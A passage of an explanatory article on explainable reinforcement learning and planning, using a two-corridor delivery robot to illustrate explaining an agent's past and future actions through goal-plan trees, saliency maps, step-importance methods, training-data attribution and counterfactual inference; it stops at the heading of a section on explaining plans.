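# Explaining what an AI agent did and what it will do: methods and user studies

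## What is the difference between explaining what an agent did and what it will do?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them until it reaches a goal or has to stop. Delivery robots, game-playing programs and language models that carry out computer tasks for their users are all agents. People who work with an agent may want to know why it did something, or what it is going to do and for what purpose. Research on answering these questions is called explainable reinforcement learning when the agent has learned its behaviour by trial and error, and explainable planning when it works out its steps in advance. Both belong to explainable AI, whose best-known methods explain single decisions, such as why a program labelled a photograph as a dog. An agent makes a series of decisions, and each depends on how the earlier ones turned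 out, so a question about its future calls for different evidence from a question about its past.

### States, policies and plans

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent is in a state, which is the description of the situation available to it, and it chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the standard formalism for this, a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards.

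A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Some policies always pick the same action in the same state, while others give each action a probability and draw one. A trajectory is one sequence of states, actions and rewards, recorded or simulated. The Q-value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

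Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s with action a

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. A world model is a learned or hand-written simulator that predicts how the environment responds to actions.

A planner uses a world model to search through possible courses of action and produces a plan, an explicit sequence or tree of intended actions. People can read the plan before the agent carries it out, but *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2021) points out that a plan gives the means to the goal without the reasons for choosing them. A learned policy, by contrast, maps the current state to the current action. It need not list any later actions, so a person who wants to know what the agent will do later has to find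 out another way.

### A robot with two corridors

Suppose a robot stands at a junction with a parcel to deliver. Each step has a reward of −1 and delivery has a reward of 10, with no discounting (γ = 1). The long corridor has no door and always takes 8 steps. The short corridor takes 4 steps if its door is open, which it is on 80% of trips. On the other 20%, the robot walks 2 steps to the locked door, 2 steps back, and 8 steps along the long corridor, for a total of 12.

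The return is therefore 10 − 4 = 6 through an open door, 10 − 12 = −2 when the door is locked, and 10 − 8 = 2 by the long corridor. The Q-values at the junction follow:

Q(junction, short) = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−2) = 4.4

Q(junction, long) = 2

The short corridor is the better choice by 2.4. If p is the chance that the door is open, the short corridor is worth 8p − 2. This equals the other option's value of 2 when p is one half, so the short corridor is better as long as the door is open on more than half of all trips.

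In the run to be explained, the robot took the short corridor, found the door locked, and got a return of −2. The long corridor would have returned 2. The short corridor was the better choice given the odds at the junction, even though it turned out 4 points worse.

A planner with this world model could print its plan: go to the door, pass through if it is open, otherwise turn back and take the long corridor. A robot that had learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm which Saulières also describes, would have no such text. It stores a number for each action in each state and, after every step, nudges that number towards the reward it has just received plus the best stored value for the state it has reached:

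Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is a small learning rate, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. After enough deliveries, the number for the short corridor settles near 4.4. But a corridor that took 5.6 steps on every trip would also give 4.4, so a reader can't tell from the number alone that there is a door, or what happens when it is locked. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) makes the general point that a Q-value compresses the agent's expectations about the future into a single number that people cannot interpret.

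### What an explanation is about, and when it comes

Explanations differ in what they describe and when they are given. A backward-looking explanation describes what has already happened and what led to it, while a forward-looking one describes what the agent will do or expects to happen. Either kind can be given before the action it concerns (an advance explanation) or after the agent has acted (an after-the-fact explanation). The robot can produce all four combinations.

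| | Backward-looking content | Forward-looking content |
|---|---|---|
| **Advance** (at the junction) | "The door was open on 80 of my last 100 trips, and that is why I have chosen the short corridor." | "I will take the short corridor. If the door is locked I will turn back, and the trip will take 12 steps." |
| **After the fact** (parcel delivered) | "I went to the door, found it locked, turned back and took the long corridor." | "On the next delivery I will try the short corridor again, and I expect a return of 4.4." |

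If an experiment compares only a forecast given before the agent acts with an account given afterwards, it changes content and timing together. Any difference it finds could come from either.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) treats when to explain and what to include as separate problems with separate algorithms. The first algorithm tracks which actions a user has come to expect after which others, and triggers an explanation only when the robot's next action would surprise the user. If the robot starts with no such record, it explains every action the first time. The second algorithm selects which beliefs, intentions and circumstances to mention. For agents that carry out longer tasks on their own, *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) recommends explaining planned actions before execution, when the user can still correct a misread instruction.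 It allows uncertainty to be explained during or after execution, since the system may not know in advance what it will encounter.

In this literature, "post-hoc" usually means after training, not after the agent acts. Saulières uses it for methods that explain a policy once learning is over. Such a method can still give its explanation before the agent's next action.

An explanation's timing is simple to establish, but its content is harder to classify as past or future, because people often answer a question about the past by referring to the future. If someone asks the robot "why did you go that way?", the natural reply is that it expected the door to be open. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), drawing on the psychologist Bertram Malle's work on how people explain behaviour, observes that "why" can mean "what for" when an act is intentional. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*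 (2026) builds this into a formal definition for agents whose programs contain explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Under that definition, the explanation of a past action consists of desires, beliefs and "valuings" (preferences between options), and the search for it begins with the goal the agent was pursuing. The robot's answer would combine a desire to deliver the parcel, a belief about the door and a preference for the short corridor. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) likewise adds an anticipatory case to its definition of a causal explanation, so that one account can cover both what led to an action and what the action was meant to bring about.

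Systems that explain learned policies also use forecasts to explain past actions. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of language models that take a user's question about a reinforcement-learning agent and choose a method for answering it. It treats "Why did the agent execute this action?" as a question with several proper answers. One answer identifies the features of the state that mattered most. Another is a forecast, which runs a simulation forward from that state and shows the rewards that the action was likely to bring.

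A mixed answer of this kind contains more than one claim. A robot that says "I took the short corridor because I expected the door to be open" is claiming that its computation at the junction favoured an open door, and that this determined its choice. A listener will probably also take it to imply that the door is usually open. The first two claims concern faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the process that produced the behaviour, and checking them requires looking inside the robot. Checking the third requires observing how often the door is open. Finding the door locked on this run doesn't refute any of the three.

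There is also no single correct distance to look ahead. Towers gives the example of a chess move that can be explained in three ways: it captures a rook, it removes the piece defending the enemy king, and it prepares a checkmate. All three can be true, but each covers a different stretch of the game.

### One recorded past, many possible futures

An agent's past actions in a run form a single trajectory. If the robot kept a log, its owner can read off the two steps to the door, the two steps back and the eight along the long corridor. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses such records in a design for robots that inspect nuclear waste stores. All sensor readings and decisions pass through one central component, which stores them. When an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, the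 component looks up the sensor reading, the agent's resulting belief that there was an obstacle, and the change of plan that followed.

The same store is of little use when a safety inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a waste drum, because the rover has never tried to go there and the store has no record of it. In the design, the explaining component instead makes the agent do a "dry run", evaluating the instruction without carrying it out, and reports the rule that blocks it. Luckcuck and colleagues expect this to require changes to the agent itself, whereas explaining the past only requires collecting what the agent already produces. They worked through the design on examples but had not yet implemented it.

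A complete log of what an agent did can still leave out why it did it. Suppose a second robot always turns left at junctions, and the left turn here happens to lead into the short corridor. Its 12-step trip would look exactly like the first robot's, but the reason for it would be different. If an agent reasons with explicit beliefs and rules, its designer can record those reasons along with its actions, but the record of a neural network's internal workings is a mass of numbers that someone must then interpret. Using a language model to answer questions about the log doesn't remove the difficulty. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* that a model without access to the robot's real execution data may make up its answers.

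Some questions about the past also concern events that no log could contain. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations, which answer hypothetical questions, as a way of revisiting the recent past, but "what if you had taken the long corridor?" is about a trajectory that never took place. The robot can answer easily here (8 steps, a return of 2) only because the long corridor never varies. If that corridor also had a door, the robot would need a world model to answer, just as it would for a forecast.

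An agent's future is a distribution over possible trajectories. *Explicability?* (2018) distinguishes a behaviour, which is one observed instance of a plan or policy, from the plan itself, which allows a set of behaviours. If the robot takes the short corridor at the junction, it has two possible futures, because the door is open with probability 80% and closed with probability 20%. Over three deliveries there are eight, and the chance of finding the door open every time is 0.8³, or about 51%, if its state on one trip doesn't affect the next. Which future occurs depends on both the agent and the world. The robot's first action at the junction depends only on its policy, provided the policy is deterministic and nobody retrains it, but its position five steps later also depends on the door.

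A forecast that gives a probability is harder to check than a report of what happened. The log can show that "I found the door locked" is false, but a single trip can hardly test "the door is open 80% of the time". Towers recalls the fourth game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in which AlphaGo put its chance of winning at 70% on move 79 and had resigned by move 141, when its estimate was below 20%. Towers takes this as evidence of a flaw in the agent. The loss by itself is weak evidence, since a program whose 70% forecasts are accurate should still lose three in ten of those games. A proper test would need the results from many positions to which the program had given the same figure.

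### Where time enters the surveys

Researchers have no agreed way of classifying explanations of reinforcement-learning agents, and they rarely make past versus future behavior the main division. Saulières, who surveyed more than 250 papers, sorts methods first by whether they explain the whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or a single action, and then by how they explain it. These criteria don't distinguish a sequence that has happened from one that is only predicted.

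Milani and colleagues, in an earlier survey with the same main title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), sort methods into three groups. Feature-importance methods identify what in the current state affected the action, such as a reading from the robot's door sensor. Methods in the second group explain behaviour through the learning process and the components of the decision problem, and might identify the training deliveries that led the robot to prefer the short corridor. Policy-level methods describe long-term behaviour, such as the habit of trying the short corridor and turning back at a locked door. In this scheme, the past is mostly the agent's training rather than the run a user has just watched, though "what led to this?" may refer to either. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead divides methods by whether they explain the agent's model,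 the reward, the state or the task.

Kim and colleagues treat "expected outcome" as a separate category of explanation, alongside feature importance, counterfactuals and policy-level explanation. Towers goes further and defines "temporal explanations" as explanations of the future goals, rewards or actions that the agent is working towards. Towers judged in 2025 that researchers had given these far less attention than the other kinds. That is odd, because these systems base every choice on an estimate of future reward.

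### What people ask

Wachowiak and colleagues assembled the largest collection of questions for robots. They showed 100 people short videos of robots doing housework, such as folding clothes or filling a dishwasher, and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each video or report, participants wrote two questions about the robot's behaviour and two broader questions that such a robot should be able to answer. This produced 1,893 usable questions, about ten times as many as an earlier collection from a university open day. Visitors to the open day mainly made conversation or asked about the university and the robot itself.

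Half of the questions are in the past tense, 48% in the present and 2% in the future. Wachowiak and colleagues note that tense is a poor guide to what a question is about. For example, "Are you considering adding any other ingredients" is in the present tense but concerns a possible future action. Their categories are more informative, although they sorted the questions by topic and did not count how many concern the past or the future.

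| Category | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of execution | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" |
| Assessment of the task or of itself | 10.7% | "How easy did you find closing the cupboard?" |
| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" |
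| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" |

The last two categories, which deal most directly with what the robot will or would do, together make up 10.4% of the questions. The 4.3% figure overstates interest in the robot's next move, because that category includes questions about which chores need doing. Only 29 questions, or 1.5% of the total, ask what the robot will do next.

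The participants were looking at tasks that a robot had finished or was in the middle of, and half of the questions had to be about what they had just seen, so we can't conclude that people care little about the future. What people already know affects what they ask. Details of execution account for 36% of the questions after written reports, which give only an outline, and 16% after videos, which show the details. The setting also affects the form of the questions. In Krarup and colleagues' small study, where 15 people questioned plans, 157 of the 168 questions were why-questions.

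The question categories rank differently by importance than by frequency. Participants rated how important it was that a robot could answer each of their own questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Potential issues ranked highest, with an estimated average of 4.01. Why-questions, the main focus of research on explanation, ranked second from bottom at 3.58, ahead only of questions about the robot's mental states. The gap is statistically reliable but not large, and no category averaged below 3.5. Experience with robots also seems to shift attention toward potential issues. The share of questions about them was 4.6 percentage points higher among the 24 participants who reported more experience than among the other 76. The more experienced group also asked less about details of execution (15.7% of their questions, against 23.3%).

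## How can an agent's past actions be explained?

The robot choosing between two corridors has delivered its parcel by the short one, but the trip scored 4 points less than the long corridor would have, and its owner asks why. The owner may want to know the robot's reason for choosing the short corridor, or which sensor reading decided the choice. The owner may also be asking about the whole trip, such as which step mattered most, which training deliveries gave the robot this habit, or whether the other corridor would have turned out better. Each of these questions has its own methods, which need different materials.

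| Question | What the method needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent's reason? | The agent's program and a log of its beliefs and actions | A list of goals, beliefs and preferences |
| What in the situation drove the action? | The state, and the agent's Q-values for altered copies of it | A score for each part of the state |
| Which step decided the outcome? | Many recorded runs, or a simulator in which to interfere with the agent | A score for each step |
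| Which experience produced the habit? | Training data (or runs that stand in for it) and the means to retrain | A group of trajectories |
| What would have happened otherwise? | One recorded run and a causal model of the environment | A changed sequence of actions and its return |

### Reasons from the agent's own record

The options of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent form a goal-plan tree, with the main goal at the top and single actions at the bottom. Under each goal are either steps, all of which the agent must carry out, or alternatives, from which it picks one.

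Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, decent free coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if Ann is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. For the kitchen it must first fetch a card, either its own or a colleague's. Suppose it fetches its own card, walks to the kitchen and gets the coffee, and someone asks why it fetched its own card. The explaining algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting three kinds of item:

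- **Desires** are the goals above the action. The algorithm skips goals that only offer a choice, because "I want kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I want coffee".
- **Beliefs** are the conditions that made the action possible, together with the failed conditions that ruled out other options.
- **Valuings** are preferences. Wherever another option was open and the agent passed it over, the algorithm reports that the agent preferred the option it took.

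The answer has six parts if Ann was out, the agent had money and a colleague's card was available. The agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, knew a staff card was available, knew Ann was not in the office, preferred its own card to the colleague's, and preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Most of that is irrelevant to someone who only wondered about the card. The contrastive version therefore takes a fuller question, "why your own card instead of your colleague's?", and uses the rejected option, called the foil, to determine what to leave out. It finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to the two actions split, which here is the choice of card. It then leaves out the goals and conditions that the two actions share, as well as choices made higher in the tree. It also leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about this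 action found nothing odd in the ones before it. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred it to the colleague's.

Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive answers were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The typical contrastive answer stopped growing once the full answer had more than about ten parts. Participants in Winikoff's user experiment did not always prefer the shorter version, though. The reduction in length depends on knowing the foil. If the questioner doesn't name one, the algorithm keeps every part that would matter for any valid foil, which in the coffee example means all six.

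There is good reason to think these explanations are faithful, because they cite the goals and beliefs the program used to select the action. The preferences they cite are less certain to be faithful, because the algorithm infers them from the choice itself. If the program had picked between the two cards at random, the explanation would still include a preference. A designer can fix this by specifying in the tree what each option is worth to the agent, an extension that Winikoff mentions.

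### Which parts of the situation drove the action

A researcher can study a neural network, which has no list of beliefs to look up, by changing its input and seeing whether its output changes. A saliency map shows the result for every part of the input, usually as a heat map laid over the picture or game board. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) introduced a version called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) in *Explain Your Move*. SARFA needs only the agent's Q-values, so it works on very different kinds of agents. They applied it to the chess program Stockfish, a Go program and agents that play Atari video games.

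In chess, SARFA removes one piece from the board, obtains the Q-values for the altered position, compares them with the originals, and repeats this for each piece. The difficult part is choosing how to compare them. One earlier method scored each piece by how much removing it lowered the Q-value of the chosen move. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, Stockfish plays White and traps Black's rook and queen with a bishop, which is protected by a knight. White's queen plays no part in this, but the earlier method highlights it because removing it makes White's position worse whatever move White plays.

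SARFA first converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, so that only differences between actions count. If â is the chosen action, s the real state and s′ the altered one:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all actions a

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Suppose the delivery robot has two inputs at the junction, a lamp that indicates the door is probably open and a sensor that detects the parcel on its back. Its Q-values are 4.4 for the short corridor and 2 for the long one, which gives the short corridor a share of 0.917. If blanking out the lamp lowers the short corridor's value to 2, its share falls to 0.5 and Δp is 0.417. Blanking out the parcel sensor instead removes the delivery reward of 10 from both corridors, leaving −5.6 and −8. The gap between them is still 2.4, so Δp is zero. The earlier score would have been 2.4 for the lamp and 10 for the parcel sensor, although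 the parcel doesn't affect which corridor the robot should take.

A part of the state can also change the chosen action's share merely by making a rival more or less attractive. In the chess position, removing a black pawn improves a different bishop move and does nothing to the one Stockfish played. SARFA corrects for this by measuring how much the removal reshuffles the other actions among themselves. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The final score S combines the two quantities so that it is low whenever either is low:

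K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

The robot has only one other action, so there is nothing to reshuffle. K is 1, and the lamp scores 0.59.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps by having three expert players mark the pieces that mattered in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's maps agreed with the experts better than those of two earlier methods, and club players solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than with the others. This is good evidence that the maps pick out what matters in the position, but weaker evidence about what mattered in Stockfish's calculation, since a program could find the right move in a way that no expert would.

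Computing a saliency map requires only the agent and the current state, so a system can show the map as easily before the agent acts as afterwards.

### Testing what a saliency map suggests

People who use saliency maps to explain an agent's behavior usually go beyond saying which pixels affected the output and claim that the agent is aiming at something or avoiding it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these proposed an account of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

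Atrey and colleagues then ran the missing kind of experiment on two Atari games, using versions they could edit. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Saliency maps are often bright around a tunnel through the wall, which is often taken to mean that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, shifting the bricks sideways should shift the bright patch with them. Instead, the patch became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and the paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

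In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's figure. One explanation is that the agent uses the score to tell where it is on a familiar route. The researchers tried freezing the displayed score, resetting it every few steps, replacing it with random numbers and making it count down. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, but the score's saliency followed almost the same course throughout, so one could not tell from the saliency map which changes did serious damage and which did little.

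The third experiment tested the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. The relationship was weak at best across 1,000 frames of Amidar, and it was positive for some enemies and negative for others. The researchers also moved enemies closer or further away and found no reliable effect on saliency.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. They propose stating each explanation as a claim that an experiment could refute, specifying which object is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and what behaviour results, and then editing the game to test the claim. Their experiments covered two games and one training algorithm. The Breakout result could also mean that the agent uses tunnels only on the side of the screen where it usually makes them, though that would still refute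 the general claim that it aims at tunnels.

Most maps also depend on unrealistic changes to the input. A blurred patch produces a picture the game could never show, and a network's response to it may reveal little about its normal play. SARFA largely avoids this in chess, where removing a piece gives another chess position, but not in Atari games, where it alters pixels. *Explain Your Move* appeared at the same time as the critique, not in response to it. The later *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) objects that such methods alter each part of the input independently, which can miss parts that matter only in combination, and proposes a learned mask instead. Better masks may make the maps more accurate, but someone who sees a bright tunnel would still have to move the bricks to find out what the brightness means.

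### Which step decided the outcome

A saliency map explains a single action. When a run of several thousand steps ends badly, the agent's owner first needs to know which steps to examine. Some methods learn a model that identifies the decisive steps, while others calculate each step's importance directly from the environment's rules, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes the first approach, using only the recorded states, actions and final rewards of many episodes, without access to the agent's network. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order, turns each step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then links related steps within an episode and related episodes with each other. A weighted sum of the results predicts the final reward, and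 the weights serve as the explanation because a step with a large weight contributes a lot to the prediction.

In the basic version of EDGE, one set of weights covers all episodes, so step 40 has the same importance in every game. To explain a particular game, EDGE adds the steps that are highly correlated with the heavily weighted ones. The weights and correlations still reflect only associations in the recordings, so a step late in a game could predict defeat very well because the agent had already lost by then.

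*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead interferes with the agent's actions. It trains a second network, the mask, which chooses at every step whether to let the agent act or replace its action with a random one. The mask is trained to replace as many actions as it can while keeping the agent's average total reward close to its original level. The important steps are those where the mask lets the agent act. In the table-tennis game Pong, the mask replaces the agent's actions while the ball is flying towards the opponent, when it hardly matters what the agent does, and lets the agent act as the ball approaches the agent's paddle. Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original by 5% on average and by 15% at most.

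To check the result, Cheng and colleagues replayed a recorded game up to the stretch that a method marked as most important, forced random actions during that stretch, and let the agent finish. If the marking is correct, the final reward should change a lot. StateMask caused larger changes than EDGE and two methods based on the agent's value estimates. In a related test, they attacked the agent at the 10% of steps that each method rated highest. In Pong, the attack cut the agent's win rate by 85 percentage points when StateMask chose the steps, by 63 when EDGE did, and by less than one when it targeted the states with the highest estimated value. In Connect 4, the cuts were 35 points for StateMask and 33 for EDGE, a difference too small to mean much.

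The replay test checks explanations by intervention, as Atrey and colleagues called for, but it intervenes on moments instead of objects on a screen. It may favour StateMask somewhat, because StateMask's training and the test both randomise actions. Retraining the agent from the marked stretches gave a more independent check. StateMask again led to the largest improvements, but they were small, at 1.9 percentage points in Pong and 2.4 in Connect 4.

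Cheng and colleagues note that the method needs a simulator wherever random actions would be dangerous, and that it can miss two important steps whose effects on the reward cancel out. The importance score identifies steps where the choice affected the reward, but it doesn't show whether the agent chose badly. At the robot's junction, replacing the short corridor with the long one loses 2.4 points on average, so the junction counts as important. On the trip with the locked door, the same replacement would have gained 4 points.

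A language model can also pick out the decisive events. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) give a model the record of a run and have it list and weight the earlier events that explain each outcome. They then move the reward back to those events in proportion to their weights and train the agent on the altered record. If two events have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, they receive three quarters and one quarter of the reward. If one of those events has its own explanation, its share can move further back.

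They tested this in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials to make tools, and gave the whole reward at the end of each episode. Standard training did barely better than random play. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, agents trained on the explanations earned about twice as much reward as agents trained with LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit. This is indirect evidence that the explanations were accurate, because rewarding irrelevant events should have slowed learning. However, the language model also uses general knowledge, such as which tools require which materials, and this knowledge can help an agent learn even if the model sometimes identifies the wrong cause in a particular run.

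When the agent is a language model, the possible causes of its behaviour include more than its earlier actions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) treats explanation as ranking everything in the run, including user messages, tool results, stored memories and system instructions, by how much each contributed to the behaviour.

### Which training experience shaped the decision

The cause of an action may lie in the agent's training. In 2023, Shripad Deshmukh and colleagues proposed a way to trace it for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Their method sorts the trajectories into clusters and, for each cluster, trains a new policy on all the others. It then attributes a decision to the cluster whose absence changes the policy most.

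Suppose the delivery robot's training data contained 100 trips by the short corridor, 80 with the door open and 20 with it locked, along with some trips by the long corridor. If the robot is retrained without the 80 open-door trips, the value of the short corridor settles near −2, and the robot takes the long corridor. If it is retrained without the 20 locked-door trips, the value rises to 6, and the robot still takes the short corridor. The open-door trips therefore explain why the robot chose the short corridor.

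In practice, people may not be able to tell what the trajectories in a cluster have in common, as *Know your Trajectory* (2025) points out. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), which tried to reproduce the 2023 results, criticises attributing each decision to only one cluster, since a behaviour may have several sources. A long trajectory can also contain several behaviours, so *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) divides trajectories into shorter segments of behaviour and attributes each action to those.

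All of this assumes a fixed data set. But many agents generate their own data as they learn, so removing one experience would change every experience after it. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends data attribution to these agents.

Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, adapt the leave-one-cluster-out idea to agents with more than one objective, such as a simulated running robot that has to be fast and save energy. The user sets the balance between the two. TREX then proceeds in five steps:

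1. It records the trained agent at that balance. In the experiments this meant 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with 5% of the actions random.
2. It cuts the recordings into slightly overlapping pieces of 20 steps and encodes each piece as a list of numbers.
3. It groups similar pieces into clusters, each of which should correspond to a behaviour such as leaping or taking short strides.
4. It trains one copy of the agent on all the pieces, and further copies with one cluster missing from each.
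5. It compares the copies' returns on each objective.

If the copy trained without leaps is slower but uses less energy, leaping was one way the agent traded energy for speed. If a copy does worse on both objectives, it may just have had poorer training data. Rajapakse and colleagues therefore score a cluster by how differently removing it affects the two objectives.

TREX uses recordings of the trained agent, not its original training data, so it can show that long leaps account for the robot's speed but not which training experiences led the robot to leap.

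### What would have happened otherwise

The owner's last question was whether the long corridor would have been better. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) presents an algorithm for answering questions like this about a series of decisions. Given a recorded run, the algorithm finds a sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most k places and would have led to a better outcome. The paper's motivating example is a doctor whose patient has not improved and who wants to know which few treatment decisions, if changed, would have made a difference.

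An ordinary Markov decision process isn't enough for this, because its transition probabilities describe what tends to happen and not what would have happened on one particular day. The method adds a variable U for the chance events at each step, such as whether someone had locked the door:

next state = g(state, action, U)

The calculation then has three stages. The first uses the recorded run to infer the chance events U, or at least their likely values. The second holds U fixed. The third changes the agent's actions and works out what would have happened.

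The recorded run shows that the door was locked. If the door stays locked and the robot takes the long corridor instead, the return rises from −2 to 2. The short corridor was still the right choice at the junction, because the robot didn't know then that the door was locked. If the robot had found the door open on 80 of 100 earlier trips, the count is now 80 of 101. This lowers the value of the short corridor only from 4.4 to about 4.34, so the robot should take it again next time.

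Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give a small example with the same structure. The best policy takes the same action in every state, but after one recorded transition, a different action is best in hindsight. An owner who corrected such agents whenever another action would have turned out better would make them worse.

Longer runs have too many alternative sequences to try one by one, so Tsirtsis and colleagues work backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the best average reward obtainable in the last r steps, starting from state s, with c changes still allowed. At each step, the algorithm compares keeping the recorded action, which leaves c changes, with taking a different action, which leaves c − 1. It calculates the reward for both, using transition probabilities adjusted for the inferred chance events, and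 keeps the larger. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, and the result is optimal for the chosen k if the causal model is right. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data and on records of cognitive behavioural therapy.

None of this explains the robot's reasons, because the calculation would be the same if the robot had chosen its corridor by tossing a coin. Another kind of counterfactual addresses the choice itself by looking for circumstances in which the agent would have decided differently. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) includes one such method, RACCER-Rewind, in a software library. The method goes back a few steps and searches for alternative past actions that would have brought the agent to a state where it made a different decision. The search favours short paths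 that the agent was likely to follow and that lead reliably to the new state. A companion method, RACCER-Advance, searches forward from the present.

In a simulated bike-sharing system, RACCER-Rewind found explanations for 99% of the 100 decisions tested, taking about 71 seconds for each. All of its alternative states were physically possible; for example, no station held more bikes than it had room for. A method that generated states from a data set without using the simulator took less than a millisecond after hours of training, but only 82% of its states were possible. The delivery robot would have switched to the long corridor if the door had been open less than half the time. After finding the door open on 80 of 100 trips, the robot would have had to find it locked on 61 more trips in a row before switching.

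### What hindsight has to assume

The hindsight calculation is harder when the long corridor can vary too. Suppose each corridor has a door that is open on 80% of trips, and the robot takes the parcel back to the depot if it meets a locked door. It therefore sees only one door on each trip. On this trip, it took the short corridor and found the door locked. Would it have got through the long corridor?

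If a caretaker always locks the two doors together, the answer is no. If the caretaker never locks both at once, the answer is yes. If the doors are locked independently, the chance of a yes is 80%. All three arrangements produce the same records, because each door is open 80% of the time and the robot never sees both on one trip. More deliveries wouldn't distinguish the arrangements, so the owner needs knowledge about the building from another source.

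Tsirtsis and colleagues fill this gap by assuming a causal model called the Gumbel-Max model. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each possible next state's probability and selects the state with the highest total. The random numbers stay the same whichever action the agent takes, which links what happened to what would have happened under a different action. One advantage of the model is counterfactual stability, meaning that the recorded outcome stays the same unless the new action makes some other outcome relatively more likely.

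The assumption can determine the answer without anyone noticing. If the designer of the two-door robot labels the possible next states "delivered" and "returned to depot" for both corridors, both actions give those states the same probabilities. The same state is then selected under either action, and the model implies that the robot would have failed in the long corridor too. If the labels also include the corridor, the four states have separate random numbers. The recorded failure then gives no information about the long corridor, and the answer becomes 80%, even though the building is the same.

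Lally and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest probability that any causal model fitting the records could give, rather than choosing a single model. For the two doors, this range is 0% to 100%, which is of little use to the owner. To narrow such ranges, they assume counterfactual stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that, in the altered run, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely than normal, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely than normal.

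In one of their examples, the range for one transition is 0 to 1 without these assumptions and exactly 0.6 with them. The Gumbel-Max model gives 0.65, which is higher than the transition's normal probability of 0.6, even though the transition could have happened in the observed run and didn't. Lally and colleagues then look for actions with the best worst-case return over the range, and their procedure ran 4 to 251 times faster than one based on the Gumbel-Max model. The ranges are narrower because of the added assumptions, not additional data, so they are only as trustworthy as those assumptions.

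Both approaches also treat the chance events at each step as independent, so the state must include everything that carries over from one step to the next. For example, a locked door is usually still locked a minute later. If the recorded state doesn't include whether the door is locked, the model will treat a second attempt to open it as independent of the first, with an 80% chance of success.

Finally, the record must include anything that influences both the action and the outcome. This holds for a robot whose program chooses actions using only its recorded state. It can easily fail in medical records, because a doctor may give a stronger treatment to patients who look more ill. If how they looked isn't recorded, the stronger treatment will seem to produce worse results. The same problem would affect the delivery robot if staff sometimes overrode its choice because they had seen someone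 lock the door.

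## How does a planner explain a plan before carrying it out?

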